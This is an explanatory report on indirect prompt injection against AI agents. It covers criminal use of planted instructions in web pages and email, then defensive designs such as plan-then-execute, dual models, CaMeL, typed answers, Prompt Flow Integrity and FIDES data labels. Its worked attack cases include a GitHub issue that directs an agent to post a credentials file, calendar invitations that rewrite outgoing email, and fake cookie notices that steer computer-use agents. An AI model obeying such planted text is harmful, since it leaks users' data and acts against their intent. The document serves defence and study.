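### Attacks by criminals

There is now plenty of evidence that criminals plant instructions in web pages. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint published reports on instructions hidden in ordinary pages. Google drew on a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, also documents such text on live websites.

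*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By October, the method had spread to email, the channel that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email security, found phishing messages written both to deceive the recipient and to manipulate the recipient's AI assistant.

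Sellers have also advertised injection tools by subscription on closed criminal forums, according to researchers at Proofpoint, another security company (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Proofpoint read this as a sign that attackers were preparing to target assistants and agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also describes tools under development.

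All of this shows attempts and preparation. There is much less public evidence of a criminal hijacking a company's agent and gaining something from it. In two of the most prominent reports of crime involving agents, the agents were the intruders' tools. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers an attacker who used AI agents to break into 27 organisations. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Separating the planes in the victims' own agents would not have helped in either case.

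Few victims have been confirmed, perhaps because successful attacks are rare, but such attacks would also be hard to detect. Researchers can search the public web for planted text, but a successful injection happens inside a company's systems, where the agent acts with a legitimate user's permissions and its tool calls may look like normal work in the logs. If a vendor or researcher simply knows of no victims, that is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than an investigation that looked for victims and found none.

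Secondary records can also present a demonstration as an attack. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated text, describes Capsule Security's work as the discovery of vulnerabilities, but its explanation of the entry classifies them as "exploited in practice" and counts a direct harm. Counting such entries would overstate the number of real thefts.

Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell protection for agents. AppOmni's report recommends its own monitoring product, and Invariant Labs credits its own scanner with finding the GitHub attack. These companies have a reason to stress the danger, and they choose which products to examine. The flaws themselves are better established, because Microsoft and Salesforce patched what the researchers reported. There is not yet any public record of how often anyone else had exploited them.

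## How does a plan fixed in advance keep untrusted text from choosing actions?

The repairs to Copilot and Agentforce mostly limited where data could go. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) focus instead on what the agent can do. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Their rule covers answers as well as tool calls, since a link in an answer can carry private data out.

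They doubt that a general-purpose agent can follow this rule reliably with current language models, so they describe six narrower designs. The table lists them roughly from least to most flexible. Context minimisation comes last because it addresses a separate threat, hostile text in the user's own message.

| Pattern | What the model sees | What is fixed beforehand | What an injection can still alter |
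|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The request, but no results | A menu of actions | Nothing, if it sits in the data |
| Plan-then-execute | The request, then the results | The list of tool calls | Whatever the plan leaves blank, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document per model | The question and the form of the answer | The answer about its own document |
| Dual model | Privileged: the request and variable names. Quarantined: contents | Which model can call tools | The contents of variables |
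| Code-then-execute | Program writer: the request. Helper models: contents | The whole program | Values, and which of the program's branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The request, then the results without the request | The point at which the software deletes the request | The first action, but not the wording of the reply |

### A menu or a list of steps

An *action selector* limits the model to choosing from a menu of actions. A shop's chatbot might return a link to the customer's last order or open the settings page for changing a password. The model matches the customer's request to one of these actions, and the software carries it out without showing the model the result. An instruction planted in the order record therefore never reaches the model. But the developer has to anticipate every useful action, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant for finding files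 would lose most of the benefit of a language model this way.

*Plan-then-execute* lets results back in but settles the actions first. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before it opens the calendar, the model writes a plan with two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank.

An outsider can put text in the calendar by sending an invitation. The model reads that text when it fills in the body, so the outsider can use it to rewrite the whole message. For example, they could ask John Doe to approve a payment, and the request would come from the user's own address. But they can't change the recipient or add a third call, because the plan already contains the address and the software runs only the steps in the plan.

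The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan commits it to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, but doesn't fix their arguments. A planted instruction could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A written plan also needs something to enforce it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines this need with machine-checked proofs. In one example, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. A planted instruction can make the model request a web address that contains the account number, which sends the number to the attacker's server.

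The leak disappears if the software revokes the fetching tool when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that this remedy works for every plan if the software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The attacker then learns only what the same plan would reveal with a model that ignored planted instructions. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

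This remedy doesn't work for the email tool in the schedule task, because the agent has to send a message after reading the calendar. The software must permit only that message. Another of Dongol's examples shows why the permission has to be precise. If the user's approval covers any one email, an injected call can use it up by sending private data first, and the planned email never goes out. If the approval covers an exact message, an injected call can send only that message. But nobody knows the text of the schedule in advance, so the permission can fix the recipient but has to leave the body open.

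### One document at a time

*Map-reduce*, named after a method for splitting a computation across many machines, isolates documents from each other. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The software starts a separate model for each file, gives it no tools, and accepts only a yes or no answer on whether the file is an invoice. A final step collects the files marked yes and emails them.

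An attacker can plant text in a file that causes it to be counted as an invoice, but they could have done the same by writing an invoice. The planted text can't change the answer about another file. The final step can be ordinary code, or a model with tools that receives the answers in a restricted form. If that model also read the files, the planted text could influence how it uses its tools.

### Two models and a controller

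The *dual model* extends this isolation to tasks that need more than a yes or no. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it two years before the other patterns had a common name. A *privileged model* takes the user's request and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. Between them is a *controller*, which is ordinary software. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

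1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email's text in place of the name, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
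6. The privileged model asks the controller to show the user `$VAR2`, and the controller substitutes the text.

The privileged model directed the whole task without reading any of the email. An instruction in the email reaches the quarantined model, which Willison expects could "go rogue at any moment", but that model can only return text.

The protection fails if untrusted text reaches the privileged model by any route, including through another model that has processed it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it on. Willison still called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake in the controller could undo the protection.

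### CaMeL

Google DeepMind researchers pointed out a gap in the dual-model design when they introduced CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the address, but text planted in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model passes the variable to the email tool without seeing its contents, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step follows the plan.

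CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value came from. It uses *code-then-execute*, in which the privileged model writes a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. For the schedule, the program could be:

```
entries = read_calendar("today")
message = ask_quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", entries)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=message)
```

A planted calendar entry can change `message` but not the address, which is written into the program. So far this matches the two-step plan. A program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can express tasks that a fixed list can't. To tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant has to email an unknown number of people it has not yet identified.

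*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the resulting property *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent stays within a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Tool results can determine which of the program's branches runs, but they can't add new ones.

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the interpreter tags each value with *capabilities*, which record the value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from which others, so `message` still counts as calendar data after the quarantined model has rewritten it. Before each tool call, a Python function called a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

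In the schedule program, a policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow the email, because the address came from the user. In Bob's case, the address came from the meeting notes, so the same policy could block the email or require the user's approval. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, also checks labels on data but lets the privileged model plan one step at a time.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the larger planning model then never receives the user's emails.

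Its drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden, and Willison is wary of any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Users who face constant approval requests because the policies are too strict may start to approve everything. If the policies are too loose, the agent may send Bob's document to the wrong address.

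### Checking and repairing the plan

Because the program is written before the agent acts, software can check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent isolates a computer from the network. CaMeL checks this rule only when the program reaches the isolation step, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the rule on every path the program could take before the first tool call. If any path skips the approval, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which revises the program.

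CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies can't easily express this because each one checks a single call. But CaMeLoT can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it includes paths that may never occur and can reject a safe program. Rules that depend on actual values still need CaMeL's checks while the program runs.

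Programs also fail for ordinary reasons, and designers disagree about whether the planner should try again. *SPA* calls its planner once per request and stops if anything goes wrong. Feedback from a failed run could carry an attacker's text back to the planner, or let the planner adjust an unsafe plan until the checks accept it.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, found that a web agent needs to be able to repair its programs because sites have undocumented rules. In one test shop, the documentation listed a product's size and colour as optional, but clothes could not be added to the cart without them. When a program fails, their agent, Baya, gives the planner the existing program and a restricted description of the error, but no content from the site.

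Baya's approach seems reasonable when programs often fail, because the planner never reads the attacker's words. An attacker who can make a step fail might still trigger a revision, so the approach's safety depends on how little information the error description can carry. CaMeLoT avoids this problem because it revises programs before the agent has read any outside data.

A planner that can't observe its environment also needs a complete and trustworthy list of tools. Chow and colleagues built this list by hand for each website. Another system, ACE, addresses the risk that a malicious tool description could mislead the planner. According to *SPA*, ACE's planner first invents the tools the user's request seems to need, and a later stage matches them to installed ones. The agent can't proceed if nothing matches.

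### Passing facts back to the planner

Some tasks require the privileged model to know something about the untrusted text. For example, an agent that fixes bugs needs information from the bug report. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents in which the quarantined model can answer the privileged one only with whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, or a choice from a list that the developer wrote. The quarantined model can't use any of these to pass on a sentence, so it can't pass on an instruction from the untrusted text.

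| Agent | What the privileged model receives | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each review | The scores of the review that contains it |
| Meeting scheduling | A list of proposed time slots | The proposed times |
| Bug fixing | The number of a file and some line numbers | Where the agent looks for the bug |

Under this restriction, the shopping and scheduling agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the bug-fixing agent's success rate fell from 49.7% to 14.6%. A score can convey a review's main message fairly well, but a line number leaves out the explanation in a bug report.

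Narrow types limit an attacker's influence but do not remove it. An attacker can write a review that gets a low score, but an honest bad review would do the same. Jacob and colleagues do not try to stop false information. They give the example of a stock-trading agent that someone could mislead with many negative posts.

The types also need limits on size. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. A single number with no upper limit could in principle do so too. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) requires a minimum and a maximum for every number. When the answer must be free text, such as a person's full name, its design shows the user the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer. The user can approve, edit or reject the answer before it reaches the main agent.

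Developers can combine typed answers with the variables of the dual model. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the privileged model reads the proposed times, while the meeting's description stays in a variable that the software later copies into the calendar. *Trident* (2026) similarly uses fixed answer formats, along with *handles*, which let an untrusted summary become the body of an email without any privileged model reading it.

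### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), a system that relies more on the user's judgement. PFI has a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent sees identifiers such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted tool results. If it needs something from the text, it sends a query to the untrusted agent and receives another identifier in return.

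Unlike Willison's quarantined model, PFI's untrusted agent can have tools. PFI controls them with access tokens, the credentials online services already use to limit what a program may do. The trusted agent's token allows access to everything the user can access. The untrusted agent's token allows access to nothing by default, but a developer can extend it to harmless tools such as web search or a public folder.

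PFI alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter the final answer or a tool call that the untrusted agent could not have made itself. The alert shows the data, its origin and its destination. For instance, if a user asks for a news summary by email, PFI shows the summary before the email goes out.

PFI also handles requests to follow someone else's instructions, such as a software installation guide. The trusted agent must explicitly request text that it can treat as a prompt, and PFI then asks the user whether to trust that text completely. If the user agrees, the text enters the trusted agent's context unchanged. The separation then depends entirely on the user's ability to recognise a malicious guide.

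Users and tool developers can reduce the number of alerts by marking sources as trusted. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user trusts a personal calendar and asks the agent to send the day's schedule to a colleague. PFI passes the calendar text straight to the trusted agent and raises no alert. But if outsiders can send invitations to that calendar, a planted entry would also reach the trusted agent, which holds full permissions. A calendar is safer to trust if the software can distinguish the user's own entries from invitations.

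### Harm without a new action

An attacker who can't add a call may still corrupt the arguments of a permitted one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to reply to an email, not knowing that it came from an attacker. The plan fixes both the reply and its recipient, but text planted in the email could make the assistant hide private information in the body of the reply. Checking the recipient would not help, because the user wanted to write to this person.

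Dongol's model of the dual design assumes that an injection can make the quarantined model's answer depend on anything in the query, including secrets. Giving the quarantined model as little data as possible is therefore safer. If it drafts the reply from the stranger's email and a folder of confidential reports, any of those reports could end up in the draft. For this reason, PFI starts each query with a fresh context, so the untrusted agent has only the data the trusted agent passed to it.

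Planted content can also make an agent take the wrong branch of a correct program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advert that looks like a cookie notice. The agent then follows the program's branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicks through to the attacker's site.

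Such agents probably give attackers more openings than agents that use named tools. Foerster and colleagues' programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's programs on a standard set of office tasks. It is also harder to write policies for such agents, because a click at a given point on the screen could log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's reading, but they consider any such check probabilistic.

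A false summary is harder still to prevent, because the agent may produce one without taking a wrong action. In Willison's example, the controller shows the user whatever the quarantined model wrote. That text might misreport the email or persuade the user to copy private data into a website. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from Baya's guarantees, along with harm from a seller whose text persuades an agent to buy a counterfeit. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* sets a stricter standard, which requires a decision to depend only on the parts of the data that matter to the task. Fixing the order of tool calls can't meet this standard, because the model still has to judge which parts matter.

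A program can sometimes avoid the problem by using ordinary code instead of the model. Chow and colleagues give the example of a request to put the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in a cart. The code can filter by price and sort by rating, so instructions in a product description have no effect, although fake ratings would still affect the choice.

All these designs trust what the user types, including any text pasted from elsewhere. *Context minimisation* deals with part of this problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query's results alone, so the customer's text can't influence the price. The pattern gives less protection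 when an agent plans several actions from the user's message, because pasted instructions can shape the plan before the software deletes them.

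## How do labels on data decide which actions are allowed?

CaMeL fixes the agent's program in advance, but it still has to check where each argument came from before it allows a tool call. That check is a form of information-flow control, a technique that predates language models by decades. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the technique in three steps: label the data, carry the labels to anything derived from that data, and check the labels before acting. The technique doesn't need a complete plan, so it also works for an agent that decides one step at a time.

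FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a good one to study because its rules are few and simple.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The *integrity label* marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The user's request is normally trusted, and a web page is untrusted. The *confidentiality label* is the set of people who may read the data, which for an email could be the sender and recipients.

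Each kind of label has an order, written ⊑, that runs from less restricted to more restricted. For integrity, trusted data ranks below untrusted data (T ⊑ U) because an agent can use trusted data anywhere it can use untrusted data, but not the reverse. For confidentiality, a smaller set of readers is more restrictive, so a document that only one person may read ranks above one that the whole company may read.

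When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that still respects both. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. For readers, the join is the intersection of the two sets. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

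A summary of both documents can go only to B and C, because A was never allowed to read the second document and D was never allowed to read the first.

Microsoft applies this to an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied. In this example, the labels prevent a careless disclosure, with no attack involved.

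These ideas come from the 1970s. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper on secure information flow arranged labels in a *lattice*, a structure in which any two labels have a join. *SPA* traces the confidentiality rule to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from people who aren't authorized to see it, and the integrity rule to Biba's model, which keeps low-integrity data from influencing actions that require higher-integrity data.

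Two levels of integrity are a simplification. A system could instead label data with the set of everyone who might have written it. The join of two labels is then their union, so the set grows with each new source. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a graded scheme, in which code merged into a project's main branch has more integrity than a comment from an anonymous user.

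### The agent loop with labels

The worker who wants a summary of project emails sent to a manager can serve as an example again. With labels added, the simplest version of the agent loop runs as follows:

1. The software labels the system message and the worker's request as trusted and public. The model's context contains nothing else yet, so the context has the same label.
2. The model asks to read the mailbox. The software gives this request the label of the whole context, because it can't tell which parts of the context influenced the model.
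3. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, checks the request's labels and allows it. The tool runs.
4. The tool returns the emails with labels attached. They are untrusted, and each has its own set of readers.
5. The software adds the emails to the context and updates the context's label with a join. The context is now untrusted, and its readers are the people who were allowed to read every one of the emails.
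6. The model asks to send the summary. This request inherits the new label, so the policy engine can see that the model chose it after reading untrusted text.

A tool's result also inherits the labels of the arguments and any stored data the tool used. If the agent saves the summary to a file and reads it back later, the summary is still untrusted.

Labels depend on what the model read, so they remain even when the model rewords it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that paraphrased a passage planted in a web page so thoroughly that no exact phrase survived in its memo. A search for matching text would find nothing, but the memo would still have the label. The drawback is that a harmless memo based on the same page would get the same label.

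Cai and colleagues also argue that this kind of tracking misses attacks that change which tool the agent calls, since these attacks may leave no trace in the call's arguments. They compared their own auditing tool with a version of FIDES that analyzes known paths from one tool to another. Their criticism doesn't seem to apply to the loop above, where the choice of tool inherits the context's label. If the context contained a poisoned search result, the redirected call would also be labeled untrusted.

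### Two policies and what each leaves open

Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies. The *trusted-action* policy permits a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The *permitted-flow* policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The request to send the summary fails the trusted-action policy because the model had already read the emails. It also fails the permitted-flow policy unless the manager was a sender or recipient of every email. That second refusal would be annoying, because the worker is probably entitled to brief the manager.

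| Policies in force | What they stop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted action only | Any consequential call that the model chose after reading untrusted text | The agent shares private data from a trusted context, because the user asked for it or the model made a mistake |
| Permitted flow only | Data reaching people who may not read it | Planted text makes the agent delete records, or send a misleading message to someone cleared to read its contents |
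| Both required | All of the above | The user can't share a document more widely, even on purpose |
| Either one suffices, for tools that send data | Planted text widening who can read private data | Planted text makes the agent send messages to people already cleared to read them |

By itself, the trusted-action policy allows *robust declassification*, meaning that the agent may release private data to new readers, but planted text can't trigger the release. The permitted-flow policy by itself limits what an attacker can gain from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, for example, an agent still followed some planted instructions to send Slack messages without links, which the policies allowed because the messages disclosed nothing to anyone new.

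*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) combines the policies by type of tool. A tool that changes something needs a trusted context, while a tool that sends data needs either a trusted context or recipients who are all cleared to read the data. Microsoft gives a sample rule for posting to a Teams channel. If the context is trusted, the message goes out. If not, the policy engine looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read it. Otherwise it asks the user, listing the people who would see the content for the first time.

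The same labels can express Willison's lethal trifecta as a rule. In the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, text in a public issue led an agent to copy data from a private repository. With labels, the agent's context would be marked both untrusted and private by the time it tried to post publicly, and Microsoft's policy forbids that combination. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never has both labels in its context and needs no approval.

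Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its user as harmless and check only tool calls, though they note the check could cover answers too. Microsoft now suggests treating a displayed link as a public channel unless its host is on an approved list. EchoLeak used this kind of link to send data out.

### One untrusted email restricts the rest of the run

A join never makes a label less restrictive. Once the model has read one untrusted email, the context stays untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every later consequential call, even those unrelated to the email. Similarly, for confidentiality, each new document can shrink the set of permitted readers but never expand it, so after a few documents the user may be the only reader left.

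Even an unnecessary step can make an agent lose permissions. In one of Costa and colleagues' test runs, the user had named the Slack channel to use, but the model retrieved a list of channels anyway. The list was untrusted, so the agent lost permissions it needed.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem *label creep* and warns that it can make agents unusable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

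One response is to estimate which messages influenced the model's output and ignore the labels of the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that measure how much information an output carries about each input. Such an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker has an incentive to make it wrong. The paper also suggests giving a less restrictive label to documentation with a valid signature from a known publisher. This seems more reliable because software can check a signature without relying on an estimate.

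### Hiding values in variables

FIDES mostly avoids the problem by not letting the model read restricted data. Before adding a tool's result to the context, the software checks each field's label. If the label would make the context more restricted, and so reduce the agent's permissions, the software stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other fields, whereas Willison's dual-model design hides every result.

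The project summary now takes three calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` returns the emails, which the software hides in `#read_emails_0`.
2. `query_llm("Summarize ...", #read_emails_0)` has a quarantined model write the summary, which goes into `#query_llm_0`.
3. `send_message(to=manager, message=#query_llm_0)` sends it.

The planning model has read no untrusted data, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted. The software replaces the variable's name with the summary before the policy check, so the policy engine receives a trusted call with one untrusted argument. The strict version of the trusted-action policy would still block this call, but a version that requires trust for the recipient and not for the body would allow it.

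Whether labels block the right actions depends on who assigned them and how carefully. Costa and colleagues report a run in which the user asked a banking agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software had hidden one transaction's untrusted description but left the dates and amounts visible as trusted data. The model decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, but anyone who pays money into an account also chooses the amount, so if this payment came from outside, a stranger had influenced a consequential action. The researchers had labelled as untrusted only the fields where their benchmark places malicious instructions, which is reasonable for a test but not for a real bank account.

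Sometimes the planning model has to read the hidden text itself, such as when a user asks the agent to complete whatever tasks are due in a to-do app. FIDES has an `inspect` tool that reveals a variable's contents, but using it makes the context untrusted for the rest of the run. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the labels and policies into account. Before revealing a variable, it must justify the decision and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. After revealing one untrusted variable, Prudentia reveals all the others too, since doing so loses no further permissions.

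Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* the text, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, the user then vouches for every sentence in the email, including any that someone planted there. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the equivalent for confidentiality. Whether it is appropriate to share private information depends on who will receive it, so they prefer to ask the user about each action.

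### One bit from an email

Many tasks need less than the full text. To create a calendar event only if one of three emails asks for a meeting, the planning model needs just a yes or no from them. Costa and colleagues set out the calls:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` stores the emails in a variable.
2. `query_llm` asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and restricts the answer to true or false. The answer goes into a second variable.
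3. `inspect` reveals that answer to the planning model.
4. If the answer is true, `query_llm` extracts the date, time and participants into a third variable.
5. `set_event` creates the event from that variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.

*Constrained decoding* enforces the restriction in the second step. The software lets the quarantined model produce only text that fits the required format, so the model can return only true or false, even if it has followed a planted instruction.

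FIDES adds this format to the label. The formats are ordered by how much information each can carry, from true-or-false to a choice from a list to free text, which has no fixed limit. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among three options at most about 1.6. In Jacob and colleagues' meeting scheduler, a calendar week has 63 one-hour slots, so each meeting time the quarantined model passes on carries up to six bits.

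Strictly speaking, the agent breaks the trusted-action rule after the third step, because its context now contains a value that an outsider influenced. The policy therefore needs an exception for untrusted one-bit values. Costa and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that a true or false on its own is unlikely to lead to an injection. They are right in the limited sense that nobody can write an instruction in one bit.

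Whether the bit is harmless depends on what the agent does with it. Here the worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, which the attacker could also have caused with a genuine meeting request. If the calendar also emails the participants, they receive data from the user's mailbox, so the permitted-flow policy should cover them. But if the user had asked the agent to release a payment once the supplier confirmed delivery by email, an attacker could trigger the payment with just a convincing false confirmation. Costa and colleagues mention a variant in which the quarantined model picks from three tasks: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, or forward an email. A developer who writes such a list should assume that an attacker will choose the most harmful task on it.

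*Can CaMeLs Talk?* establishes control-flow integrity for its agents, which also permits this kind of influence. This property is weaker than requiring that untrusted data have no effect on what an agent does.

FIDES's format labels also don't track how much information accumulates over several answers. Joining two true-or-false labels gives another true-or-false label, even though 20 such answers can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) cases. This matters much more for keeping secrets than for integrity, as long as the trusted planning model writes the questions, because an attacker would have trouble turning 20 answers to someone else's questions into a command. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a way secrets could leak in CaMeL, which retries failed runs. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on private data, so each failure may reveal a bit. CaMeL doesn't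 track information through the retry loop, so enough retries could reveal a whole secret, such as a 128-bit key from 128 well-chosen bits.

Garby and colleagues also object that someone auditing a run can't tell whether a small value that FIDES let through was an intended exception or a leak. There is little evidence either way, since Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they tested, and most of their benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

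### The issue-triage agent, call by call

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces it with an agent that sorts the issues on a public GitHub repository. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Label on its result | Rule for calling it |
|---|---|---|
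| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Allowed in any context |
| `read_file` | Trusted, private | None |
| `post_comment` | Not specified | The context must be public |
| `write_file` | Not specified | The context must be trusted |

An attacker opens an issue that looks like a bug report but also tells the agent to read a credentials file and post its contents as a comment. Untrusted results are hidden from the main model by default, but Microsoft's walkthrough turns this off, so the model reads the attacker's text directly. The walkthrough then assumes that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

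| Call | Decision | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` on the attacker's issue | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
| `read_file` on the credentials | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
| `post_comment` with the credentials | Blocked, because the context is private | Unchanged |
| `write_file`, if the attacker had asked for that instead | Blocked, because the context is untrusted | Unchanged |

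The attack opened the credentials file, but FIDES blocked the next call, which would have sent the data out. In this configuration, FIDES then asks a human to approve the blocked call and names the tool and the label responsible. A maintainer who approved the request without checking it would publish the credentials. By default, FIDES refuses such calls outright.

The post is inconsistent about when FIDES blocks `post_comment`. Early on, it says FIDES blocks the call while any untrusted content is in scope, but in the walkthrough the call fails only because the context is private. The difference matters if an attacker wants the agent to post something that isn't secret, such as bad advice or a link to malicious software.

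Microsoft's product documentation most likely means that untrusted text alone doesn't block the comment, so a planted instruction could still make this agent post a public comment in the project's name. The documentation changes the early sentence to "untrusted/private content", which could mean either label or both. But the only rule it attaches to `post_comment` is the limit on confidentiality, and the rule against untrusted contexts appears only on `write_file`. It also describes the second call, to `read_file`, as allowed, even though `read_issue` is the only tool on the configuration's list of tools that may run in an untrusted context. FIDES therefore apparently doesn't refuse every tool missing from that list.

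A developer can close this gap by also applying the `write_file` rule to `post_comment`. With hiding turned off, though, an agent that had read an issue would then need approval to reply to it.

The two sources also differ on how FIDES treats results from a tool that the developer forgot to label. According to the release post, it treats them as trusted and public. According to the documentation, it treats them as untrusted and public by default. The documentation describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If the developer had forgotten to label `read_file`, the credentials would have counted as public, and the documented rules would have allowed `post_comment` to publish them.

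### Explicit secrecy and what it omits

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Imagine two versions of a company's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets. This is written *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂. Let *g* be the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

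if *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ʟ *g*(*d*₂).

If the agent makes the same calls in both versions, the public data still matches afterwards. So an outsider who sees only that data can't learn a secret from what those calls wrote.

The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input and that the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its addresses, for example, but acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. They also mention that a company might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. Any guarantee about that document would then depend on the detector being right.

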